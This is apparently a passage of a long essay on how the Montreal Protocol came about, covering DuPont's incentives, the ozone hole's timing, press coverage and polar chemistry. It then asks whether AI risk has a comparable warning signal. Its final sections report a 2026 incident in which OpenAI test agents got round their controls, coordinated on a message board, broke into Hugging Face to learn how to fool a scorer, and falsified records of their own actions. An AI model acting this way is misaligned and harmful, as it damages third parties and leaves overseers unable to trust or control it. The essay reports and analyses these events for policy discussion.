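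But nobody would pay 5 or 10 times as much for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale. Only governments could take CFCs off the market, and DuPont needed the main governments to act together, because it would lose more ground to European rivals if the American government acted alone. A freeze would be enough at first, since customers in growing industries would not keep relying on a chemical that might run short. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont backed international controls largely because they would turn a barely profitable business into a more profitable one. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later described the chemical business in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* as one where "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Limits on CFCs would raise their price while they were still sold and create demand for the substitutes.

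*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998) puts the expiry of the CFC patents in the 1940s, some four decades before DuPont changed its position. That is too early to support a familiar version of this argument, that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

Fear of American regulation mattered too. In 1980 the EPA had formally found that CFCs from refrigeration and other uses were a danger. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the environmental group sued when the Reagan administration failed to act on this finding, and the settlement obliged the agency to decide on domestic CFC production. By 1986, Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry moved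 first.

Commercial rivalry also affected what the treaty limited. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40 per cent of what they produced, so as the limits tightened they could have kept supplying their own users by exporting less, and Reinstein thought this would have given them control of the world market. The Americans wanted to limit consumption. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission worked out that the treaty could limit both. Each was under instructions to hold his position, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it, and both then promised to take the idea home as if it were new to them. Reinstein had to push it through over the objections of the EPA, which wanted to be tougher on the Europeans.

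### What the companies had ready in 1987

DuPont did not welcome a fast phase-out, as it might have done if it expected to profit from the end of CFCs. In June 1986 Steed and Mac McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the company, tested various production forecasts and found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost all of them. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. The company maintained that existing emissions posed no imminent hazard. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted 10, and it accepted the 50 per cent cut as better than stricter rules at home. NRDC recalls that the industry was still fighting an international phase-out after the EPA and the State Department had come to support one.

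DuPont's resistance continued after the signing. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by campaigners, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which Richard Heckert, the company's chairman, told senators that the scientific evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont did not have finished substitutes either. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too costly, and in the early 1980s the company stopped funding the research. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, but Maxwell and Briscoe describe its progress as limited. In 1986 the industry estimated that substitutes would take about five years to develop. DeSombre notes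 that negotiators began without knowing how severe the harm would be or how much it would cost to prevent.

Low costs were therefore partly a result of the treaty. DuPont had abandoned its research because it saw no market, and the prospect of international limits gave it one. Barrett makes a similar point about the protocol's later revisions, arguing that companies have a reason to look for a good alternative once they know that finding one will lead governments to phase out the old chemical. A government that had insisted on cheap substitutes before agreeing to limits would have been waiting for research that the largest producer had stopped funding.

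Low profits on CFCs also do not explain why DuPont changed its mind about controls in 1986 rather than earlier. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont already knew which chemicals might replace them. Yet in 1980 it helped to organise the Alliance to resist new controls. By 1986 the use of CFCs was growing again, the EPA was calling for deep cuts, and the ozone hole was in the news. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", and they conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary.

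The expected profits were also uncertain. Electronics makers, who bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for a replacement from the company.

The claim that expensive controls would have defeated the treaty is harder to dismiss, because delegates could not easily replace halons. The parties agreed only to freeze these chemicals, although they include the most destructive substance on the treaty's list. Countries used much less halon than CFC, which made controlling halons less pressing. They also had no good alternative for fire extinguishers in aircraft cockpits, and Reinstein recalls that the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to protect military uses. He says that how fast the parties could phase out halons depended on what might replace them. Delegates had the same scientific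 assessment for both groups of chemicals, but they agreed to cut only the one that industry said it could replace.

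## What the record shows about the three accounts

Dates are the simplest check on the three explanations of the treaty: that the pictures created a sense of crisis, that delegates worked from forecasts and left the ozone hole out, and that governments agreed because giving up CFCs was cheap. For example, the maps cannot explain why a government changed its position before August 1985, when Pawan Bhartia showed the first ozone map in Prague. None of the three explanations fits the dates completely.

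### Positions and pictures, date by date

The United States changed its position on international CFC controls in 1983. *Dynamic International Regimes* (Gehring, 1994), which draws on UNEP's meeting documents, describes the American delegates at the early sessions as silent on, if not hostile to, such controls. In July 1983 UNEP's secretariat asked governments to comment on a Nordic proposal to limit CFC sprays. The Americans replied that there was "significant cause for concern" about CFCs and that they now supported a ban on nonessential sprays. When the working group met again that October, NASA had not yet processed that month's satellite readings, which later produced the first map of the ozone hole.

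Forecasts do not explain the American change either. The UNEP committee that assessed ozone science had just lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from 5–10 per cent to 3–5 per cent. Gehring points instead to new leadership at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and to the environmentalists' lawsuit, which threatened to bind only American companies. This supports the economic explanation, or at least the part about competition.

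In 1983 the United States asked other countries only to do what it had already done at home. By December 1986 it wanted eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent in all uses of CFCs. The ozone hole, the international assessment and DuPont's new position all became known between those dates. The hole may help explain why the United States later asked for so much more, but it cannot explain why the country changed sides, which it had done by 1983.

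The European Community moved later. In November 1982 its environment ministers decided that they needed no new measures before 1985. Britain called the Nordic proposal "unnecessary and unsound". By January 1984 the Community no longer rejected a protocol outright, but it offered only limits that it already met: a 30 per cent cut in CFC use in spray cans and a cap on production capacity. The cap put little pressure on producers because many factories were running below capacity.

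The Community then held this position for three years. According to Grundmann (1999), *Transnationale Umweltpolitik zum Schutz der Ozonschicht*, a German study of ozone policy in the United States and West Germany, its delegates still had the 1980 mandate when formal talks opened in December 1986. The British paper in *Nature* had appeared 19 months earlier, and the map in the *New York Times* 13 months earlier.

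| Date | News and pictures of the ozone hole | Official positions |
|---|---|---|
| November 1982 | None | Community ministers want no new measures before 1985 |
| Autumn 1983 | None | United States supports a ban on nonessential sprays |
| January 1984 | None | Community offers limits it already meets |
| May–November 1985 | British paper, first maps, *New York Times* article | Community position unchanged |
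| December 1986 | American newspapers now cover the subject regularly | United States seeks cuts of up to 95 per cent; Community mandate still that of 1980 |
| March 1987 | *Nova* film shown in the United States the month before | Community ministers accept a freeze and a 20 per cent cut |
| September 1987 | *Nova* film shown in Britain on 3 September | Both sides accept 50 per cent |

Belgium replaced Britain as chair of the Community in January 1987, and the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang dated the change in the Community's position to between February and April. By then, industry representatives had left most European delegations or lost control of them. The change of chair can explain why the Community moved in early 1987 rather than in 1986. The pictures may have contributed, especially if Robert Watson showed them to officials between February and April, but they had been available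 for more than a year and so cannot explain the timing.

West Germany had moved further by February 1987, when its delegate said that his country, Denmark and the Netherlands would support a 50 per cent cut. The rest of the Community's move from 20 to 50 per cent between March and September still needs explaining. That spring, Lang himself thought that only 10 to 20 per cent was achievable over the next decade.

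Bargaining explains the number fairly well. The midpoint between the two opening figures is:

(95 + 20) ÷ 2 = 57.5 per cent

Grundmann cites Edward Parson's observation that the scientific evidence supported either no cut or one much deeper than 50 per cent. The Europeans could meet the 50 per cent target quickly by giving up CFCs in sprays, as the Americans had urged for years. Cheap substitutes made the target tolerable, but they had been just as cheap in 1985, when the Community refused any new limit.

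### Counting newspaper articles

If public alarm moved governments, coverage should have been heavy before they changed position and heaviest where they moved furthest. Grundmann's counts of articles in leading American and German publications support the first expectation only weakly and the second hardly at all.

The American national press published almost nothing about the ozone layer in 1985, more than twenty articles in 1986, and more than twice as many in 1987. The *New York Times* alone printed over a hundred between 1985 and 1990. Coverage in Germany doubled every year from 1986 to 1988, but from a much lower base. The *Frankfurter Rundschau*, one of the two most active newspapers there, printed about twenty articles from 1985 to 1990.

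The rise in American press coverage after 1985 is good evidence that the ozone hole brought the subject back into the news. But the United States had changed sides in 1983, when coverage was near its lowest. After the discovery, political events prompted more American articles than scientific events did, so some of the coverage resulted from the negotiations. Coverage peaked in 1988 in Germany and in 1989 in the United States, both after the signing of the Montreal Protocol.

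West Germany is the hardest case for the account that credits the press. It moved closer to the American position than any other large CFC producer in the European Community, yet its newspapers hardly mentioned the subject in the weeks before Montreal. The weekly *Die Zeit* first used the word *Ozonloch* (ozone hole) in July 1986, and no West German newspaper put the issue on its front page until 27 July 1987.

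Grundmann finds that German coverage began with the climate. In January 1986 a group in the German Physical Society warned of a coming "climate catastrophe" and listed CFCs among the gases responsible. A year later, scientists and environmental groups wrote an open letter to Chancellor Helmut Kohl that demanded a ban on CFCs and put their effect on the climate ahead of their effect on the ozone layer.

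The Max Planck Society's *How is the hole in the ozone layer?* traces Germans' first understanding of the danger to a *Der Spiegel* cover showing a black hole in a blue sky and a giant spray can. This appears to be the cover of issue 49 of 1987, which came out more than two months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. The government had other reasons to act earlier. The Chernobyl disaster and chemical spills in the Rhine had alarmed voters in 1986, the Greens gained seats in January 1987, and one of Grundmann's interviewees recalled that the government had settled its course by about 1985. Social Democrats cited the hole's probable link to CFCs when they moved for a ban in December 1986, but it was one argument among several.

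In his later paper, Grundmann treats the ozone case as one where an active government and high public expectations went together. This holds when the United States is compared with the Community as a whole, but not for West Germany. His newspaper counts also leave out television, and officials who had seen Watson's slides did not depend on newspapers for their information.

### What the participants remembered

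In the mid-1990s Grundmann interviewed about fifty scientists, officials and company representatives. He reports that everyone except the defenders of the official version conceded that the ozone hole had been absolutely decisive for the compromise. One participant responded to the official version with "Bullshit!", and another called the hole a sledgehammer.

The defenders he names are mainly Benedick, Lang and UNEP's Mostafa Tolba. They knew the negotiations best but also had the strongest interest in describing the treaty as purely precautionary. Many of the people on the other side were scientists, who knew less about how ministers had decided. The number of witnesses on each side is therefore weak evidence.

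Some of the memories also do not fit the dates. One interviewee said that "things started to fit together" once scientists had found enormous amounts of chlorine monoxide (ClO) over Antarctica. Another remembered hearing bad news about ozone while queuing for a conference badge in Montreal. The decisive aircraft measurements date from August and September 1987, but the chairman's draft proposing cuts totalling 50 per cent was dated 30 April. Leaked results could have made governments more willing to accept that draft, but they came too late to shape it.

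Delegates had also heard Watson's claim, made to *New Scientist* about ten days before the conference, that ozone had fallen by about 3 per cent globally and that CFCs were almost certainly to blame. This weakens Benedick's description of the treaty as made entirely without measured losses, though the scientific panel studying those losses had not yet reported.

Even an unexplained ozone loss could weaken the case for waiting. Grundmann cites a RAND Corporation study of the CFC decision, discussed in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 1987. It concluded that further regulation was a good investment if policymakers put the chance of eventually needing strong controls above 50 per cent, and a poor one if they put it below 30 per cent. The hole could have changed a minister's decision by raising that estimate from, say, 25 to 55 per cent. No one has found a record of European ministers' estimates.

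Bhartia and McPeters, who made the first map, are more cautious than many of Grundmann's witnesses. They write that the discovery arguably did not directly influence the signing of the Protocol, but that it greatly influenced the public and policymakers in accepting the later phase-out. Bhartia had made a larger claim in his 2012 interview. One reason to take the later version seriously is that it gives his own work less credit. It also fits what happened after scientists explained the hole.

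### How clouds turn chlorine loose

In most of the stratosphere, the majority of the chlorine from CFCs is held in two inactive compounds, HCl and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists had to explain what released so much of it over Antarctica, and why this happened only in spring.

During the polar night, strong winds circle the continent and cut its air off from warmer air to the north. The temperature falls below about −78 °C, cold enough for thin clouds of nitric acid and water to form even in the very dry stratosphere. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia and their colleagues proposed that the two locked-up forms of chlorine react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles:

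HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, and the larger particles sink and carry it away. Otherwise, nitrogen compounds would turn the active chlorine back into chlorine nitrate. When the Sun returns in late August and September, even weak light splits Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which begin to destroy ozone and form ClO.

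The chain that Molina and Rowland described in 1974 cannot go much further under these conditions, because its second step needs free oxygen atoms and there are very few at 15 to 20 km when the Sun is low. Luisa Molina and Mario Molina found another route in the laboratory. Two ClO molecules join to form a dimer, a molecule made of two identical parts:

ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

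2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

M is any air molecule that carries off the spare energy. Adding up the three lines leaves:

2 O₃ → 3 O₂

The cycle regenerates ClO, so it can repeat. Two ClO molecules must meet to start it, so the rate of that step rises with the square of the ClO concentration. If ClO increases a hundredfold, the step goes 100² = 10,000 times faster, so a process that hardly matters elsewhere can destroy most of the ozone in a layer of Antarctic air within weeks. The loss stops when the air warms, the clouds evaporate, and the chlorine returns to its inactive forms.

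### The flights of August and September 1987

There were two main rivals to the chlorine explanation. Some scientists thought that rising air was replacing the ozone-rich layer with ozone-poor air from below. Others thought that a peak in the Sun's activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. An expedition to the American base at McMurdo in 1986 found evidence that favoured chlorine but did not clearly prove it was the cause, so more than 100 scientists took part in a larger campaign the next winter. According to Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988), some made measurements from the ground and from balloons, while others used aircraft.

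The aircraft flew from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One, an ER-2, the research version of the U-2, carried instruments for ozone and ClO into the isolated polar air at about 18 km. On 23 August, ClO rose steeply as the plane crossed into that air, but ozone was about the same on both sides. On 16 September, the day governments signed the treaty, ClO rose to about one part per billion inside, roughly a hundred times its level outside, and ozone fell by more than half over the same stretch of the flight. Even small rises in ClO matched dips in ozone.

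High ClO came first and the ozone disappeared over the following weeks, so it is unlikely that the two gases varied together only because both depend on latitude. Other measurements were evidence against the rival theories. Air rising from below would have brought plenty of nitrous oxide, a gas released at the ground, but the scientists found little of it. They also found low levels of nitrogen oxides, whereas the solar theory required high levels.

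NASA and its partners announced the main results in Washington on 30 September 1987. Tolba began pressing for an early review of the treaty within weeks of the signing. The computer forecasts behind the delegates' 50 per cent cut had left out reactions on cloud particles, which scientists now knew were the most destructive process in the stratosphere.

### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

The explanation of the hole did not by itself persuade DuPont, the largest producer. Its chairman sent senators a letter opposing dramatic cuts on 4 March 1988, five months after the Washington announcement.

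On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, Watson's group of more than 100 scientists studying the satellite and ground records, reported its findings. After allowing for natural cycles, the panel found that average ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986, and by 2.3 to 6.2 per cent in winter. That band includes most of the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. The panel also concluded that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole.

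On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, but did not say when. A company representative called the decision "a result of pure, hard, cold science". Sherwood Rowland told Grundmann that it "pulled the plug on all of the industrial arguments" about uncertainty, because other manufacturers could not claim to need more evidence than DuPont did.

DuPont had reason to favor this explanation, since it prided itself on its science, but the timing supports it. The evidence changed between 4 and 24 March, while the likely cost of substitutes did not change much. The new evidence on 15 March was mainly a set of numbers about the northern hemisphere, with no striking picture. The hole had already been on television for two years.

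Money still explains why DuPont could move so quickly. It spent $5 million on research into substitutes in 1986, $10 million in 1987 and $30 million in 1988, compared with $3–4 million a year in the late 1970s. The treaty had already limited CFCs, so the company was giving up a business that could no longer grow. Its rivals were also developing substitutes. All the main producers held patents on likely candidates, and in 1990 Britain's ICI opened the first large plant for HFC-134a, a replacement for CFC-12 in refrigeration.

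### From a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out

The explanation of the ozone hole affected policy most clearly by changing how targets were set. In Montreal, delegates had asked how much ozone the world would lose under a given cut. After the signing, Watson and his NASA colleague Michael Prather asked how much chlorine the atmosphere could hold before a hole appeared. To close the hole, governments had to bring chlorine back down to that level, about 2 parts per billion.

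Grundmann reports calculations that under the original Montreal Protocol, chlorine could still reach 11 parts per billion by the end of the twenty-first century. Only one of the scenarios that scientists compared brought the level down to 2 parts per billion by the middle of the century. It required ending CFC production by 2000 and eliminating other chlorine compounds, including carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and some of the proposed substitutes.

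Governments moved faster than they had before 1987. Britain changed sides in 1988, when Margaret Thatcher began to support strict limits. One interviewee thought Thatcher had watched the rise of the German Greens and wanted to keep the issue from them. In March 1989 European Community ministers agreed to end CFC use by 2000 at the latest, and the United States followed. In May about eighty countries made a similar declaration in Helsinki. The treaty's technical experts then found that a cut of at least 95 per cent by 2000 was feasible.

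In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005. They also created the fund for developing countries, which was to have up to $240 million for its first three years. The United States opposed the fund until shortly before the meeting, although American companies and senators from both parties supported it. India and China had made it a condition of joining.

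Public alarm also mattered in this period, whether or not it was accurate. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole might open over the Arctic that winter. Senator Al Gore spoke of an ozone hole over Kennebunkport, the Maine town where President George H. W. Bush had a holiday home. The Senate voted 96–0 to bring the American phase-out forward from 2000 to 1995, and Bush soon adopted the earlier date. By April NASA reported that the air had warmed suddenly and that only about 10 per cent of the ozone had been lost. Scientists Grundmann interviewed called the warning premature, and one called it a mistake. That November, in Copenhagen, the parties brought the end of CFC production in industrial countries forward to 1996.

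By this time it is hard to doubt that the hole mattered, since governments had used it to define the goal and politicians openly cited it in their arguments. The evidence supports a smaller claim about the 1987 signing. The hole probably made it harder for reluctant governments to reject limits altogether, but the United States had changed sides before the hole was known, the Community's internal politics explain the timing of the European shift better than the hole does, and the 50 per cent figure looks like a compromise.

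### Papers that could settle the rest

The UNEP documents that Gehring used record what delegates proposed, but seldom why. The reasons are more likely to be in the papers of the European Commission, the Council of environment ministers and the British, French and West German governments from March to September 1987. If the pictures mattered, briefing notes from the weeks before a change of position should mention Antarctica or a presentation by Watson. If cost was decisive, the papers should include calculations by trade and industry ministries that giving up CFC sprays would be enough to meet the target. Notes that mention only the common models and what the Americans were offering would support Benedick's account.

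Better testimony would also help, because the interviews quoted as evidence of the hole's influence are mostly anonymous and took place at least seven years afterwards. A diary or letter from September 1987 would be better evidence than another recollection, particularly if it named a government that changed its mind. Watson's travel records and slides could show which officials he briefed and when, and historians could then check whether the governments he visited changed position sooner than those he did not.

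### The ozone layer since the treaty

World production of CFCs fell by more than half between 1986 and 1992. To estimate what this prevented, a NASA-led team under Paul Newman ran an atmospheric model in 2009 in which no one regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3 per cent a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 per cent. The polar losses lasted all year. In the 2050s the tropical lower stratosphere became cold enough for the kind of chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica, and ozone there collapsed. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer.

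The treaty should not get credit for all of that difference. Without it, the United States might well have restricted CFCs on its own, and other countries are unlikely to have watched losses of that size for decades without acting. But the simulation includes the surface reactions that the delegates' models lacked, so it shows how far the 1987 forecasts understated the danger.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly, because the CFCs already in the air last for decades. The 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP found that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled substances. If they keep to current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11. They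 later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The next assessment is due by the end of 2026.

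## Whether AI risk already has a visible signal

The ozone hole gave governments a visible signal, meaning a measurement that showed a predicted danger was real and that people outside the field could understand. Some writers on artificial intelligence have argued since 2017 that AI will never produce one. Others think it produced one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. Knowing what made the ozone hole persuasive helps in judging between these views.

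### Six properties of the ozone signal

Scientists measured ozone in Dobson units (DU), so they could compare a reading from Halley with one from Switzerland or from a satellite. They argued about causes and forecasts but agreed on what 150 DU meant.

Ozone researchers also had a long baseline, because readings at Halley station in Antarctica began in 1957. Without the earlier readings, a value of 200 DU in 1983 would have seemed like a peculiarity of Antarctica rather than a sign of ozone loss.

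Independent confirmation came from a second instrument. NASA's satellite found the same loss that the British had measured from the ground.

A layperson could understand the result, at least once NASA had mapped it. The hole also came back every Antarctic spring. Anyone who dismissed the 1985 hole as a fluke had to explain why it returned in 1986, and scientists could plan an expedition for the following August knowing there would be something to measure.

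Finally, governments could regulate the suspected cause. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. Fickling (2023), in *A 36-year-old treaty is slowing the Arctic meltdown*, points out that the wider family of fluorine gases has only a few niche uses, while fossil fuels are used throughout the economy.

The shared unit, the long record and the second instrument convinced scientists, the map reached the public, and the list of chemicals gave governments something to limit. The map did not appear in a newspaper until six months after the British paper, and proof of the cause came only after the treaty.

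### No fire alarm for AI

The best-known argument that AI will have no such signal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. He drew on a 1960s psychology experiment in which students sat in a room that was filling with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, while those sitting with people who ignored the smoke mostly stayed where they were. Yudkowsky thinks they saw the danger but did not want to look foolish.

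A fire alarm lets people leave a building without losing face, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though it is poor evidence of a fire. In the passage reproduced by Isegoria's *What’s a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky cannot recall a single alarm in his life that turned out to mean a fire, and he considers smoke under a door much better evidence. He argued that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. People who wait for one will, in the best case, "not act until it's too late to help much", according to the lines quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

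Later events have mostly supported his view on AGI itself. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, lists feats that people once thought would show that AGI was near, such as winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI systems have now done all of these without causing general alarm. The explainer also distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have been a fire alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. An AI trying to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot, an incident serious enough to show a larger danger without being a catastrophe.

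By that definition the ozone hole was closer to a warning shot. No model had predicted it, so nobody had named it in advance as the sign to wait for, but it still changed the debate. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore compatible with an AI incident changing the debate in the same way, without any earlier agreement about what it would mean.

Until the summer of 2026, though, most writers who compared AI with climate change or other global dangers found no such incident. Congdon (2025), in *An Inconvenient Truth*, wrote that AI had yet to have a moment like Al Gore's 2006 climate film. He thought the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had both come close in 2025 without causing a comparable reaction. Singh, in a blog post for the *Times of Israel*, worried about people handing their reasoning over to machines. He expected no "Hiroshima moment" because this change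 would be visible only in retrospect.

*Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the public's trouble seeing AI progress to its pace. Earlier advances were distinct events that the public noticed. Models now improve from month to month, and a casual observer is like someone beside a racetrack, to whom a car doing 150 mph and one doing 400 look the same. The problem is legibility, since the experts in the essay can see the difference.

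Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, wrote in June that the world had built an enormous response to climate change over forty years, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Paris Agreement and compulsory financial disclosures, but was barely taking AI seriously. He admitted that even the climate response was not enough. His comparison is a reason not to expect too much of a signal, because governments have moved slowly on climate change even though scientists have an agreed quantity to measure and a temperature record that goes back well over a century.

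*Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, a February 2026 commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, raised a more practical difficulty. If an AI system began to behave strategically or form its own goals, it was unclear what evidence would compel regulators to act, or whether they would know what to look for. The history the commentary recounts shows that one event can be enough to prompt regulation, though usually late. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet create gene-edited babies, but there was no binding rule. China made it a crime only after a Chinese researcher announced in 2018 that he had done it.

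### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months after that commentary, an incident occurred that looked like the warning shot in the explainer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes tests of how well the company's unreleased models could hack. OpenAI ran the models as agents, systems that act on a computer with little supervision. In each of a series of puzzles, an agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, and with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have.

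The 898 puzzles included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Some got round the controls and began leaving messages for one another on what became a shared message board. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the attack three days later, without knowing whose AI was responsible.

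OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, when an alert went off after other agents had attacked one of its own research clusters. The next day it connected them with the Hugging Face breach, and on 21 July it said so publicly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. NASA and the British had a similar problem in 1984, when each group had data that the other needed.

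Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had not published a number but accepted theirs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

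Their main correction concerned the motive. Early reports, based on what OpenAI and Hugging Face knew in July, said that the agents wanted the answers to the test. But within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked on every puzzle. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agents assumed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI later said that its scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

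The investigators found that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions, though they rarely seemed intent on deceiving people. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* highlights another finding, that between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human but none did.

The review covered only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, not OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to go through them. That model had taken a small part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted reviewers to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators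 get.

### What the other laboratories found

The news prompted other developers to review their own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies. It blamed a mistake in how an outside evaluator had set up the tests. Digital Spirits' newsletter essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* judges these cases, on the public evidence, less serious than OpenAI's, and adds that Meta disclosed its own incident on 6 August.

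80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* gives the fullest list of incidents, though the careers charity that publishes it has ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. In September independent researchers showed that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German wiki in May and June. OpenAI then confirmed an earlier attack on RubyGems, a software service, but said the agents had done only "benign tasks".

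Before any of this, METR had recorded dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. There may be many more. California has sued OpenAI. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report based on NBC News, says the complaint alleges that the company admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing and made 27 of them public. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit.

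### How the attack compares with the ozone hole

The attack did best on independent confirmation. Hugging Face had its own evidence before it knew who was responsible, and *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events. OpenAI then traced the same attack from its side. This resembles a ground station and a satellite finding the same ozone loss. But the most worrying findings come from the agents' recorded reasoning, which only OpenAI has.

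The basic story, that a company's AI broke into another company to cheat on a test, is also easy to understand. It is harder to see why this matters to someone who has never heard of Hugging Face, because the damage was small. The ozone hole had the same problem, since few people live in Antarctica. But by 1985 newspapers had been linking ozone loss to skin cancer for over ten years. The public has no equally familiar account of how an AI system that cheats on a test might one day harm them.

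There is no agreed quantity for measuring AI risk. The figure of twelve hundred agents reflects the size of the test as much as the danger of the models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. That was an informed impression, and no measurement could prove her wrong if another expert felt it was 5 per cent. An equivalent of the Dobson unit would have to come from measured rates and trends instead of single incidents.

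There is also no baseline for how often such behaviour occurs. One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the company did not work out what it meant until after the July attack. Anthropic found its three cases only when it searched its old test runs. Nobody can say whether such behaviour was rarer in 2025 or whether nobody was checking for it.

The incidents recur, as the ozone hole did, but any country with the right instrument could check for the hole, whereas AI incidents come to light when a company runs a test, searches its records and decides to publish. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no existing policy would have required either company to tell the public, or even the government. A year with few reported incidents could mean that models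 had become safer, that companies had stopped publishing, or that agents had become better at altering their records.

There are too many candidates for a cause that governments could regulate. OpenAI names four patterns in its models' behaviour, including cheating for reward and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Toner points to the use of unreleased models inside companies, which current rules don't cover. Others blame careless testing, or the attempt to build such powerful systems at all. Each diagnosis leads to a different law, whereas in 1985 everyone who blamed people for ozone loss suspected the same few chemicals.

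### What followed, to December 2026

Politicians reacted within days. Most of the dates below up to mid-September come from 80,000 Hours. Later dates come mainly from *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Event | Link to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,386 employees of AI companies ask the US government for tools to slow automated AI development | Came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, on a wider subject |
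| 3 August | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and 15 Republican state attorneys general write to OpenAI | Direct |
| 10 August | 30 House Democrats send OpenAI 23 questions | Direct |
| 27 August | More than 100 companies sign a non-binding pledge on defence against AI-driven cyberattacks | Likely |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | They cite the attack |
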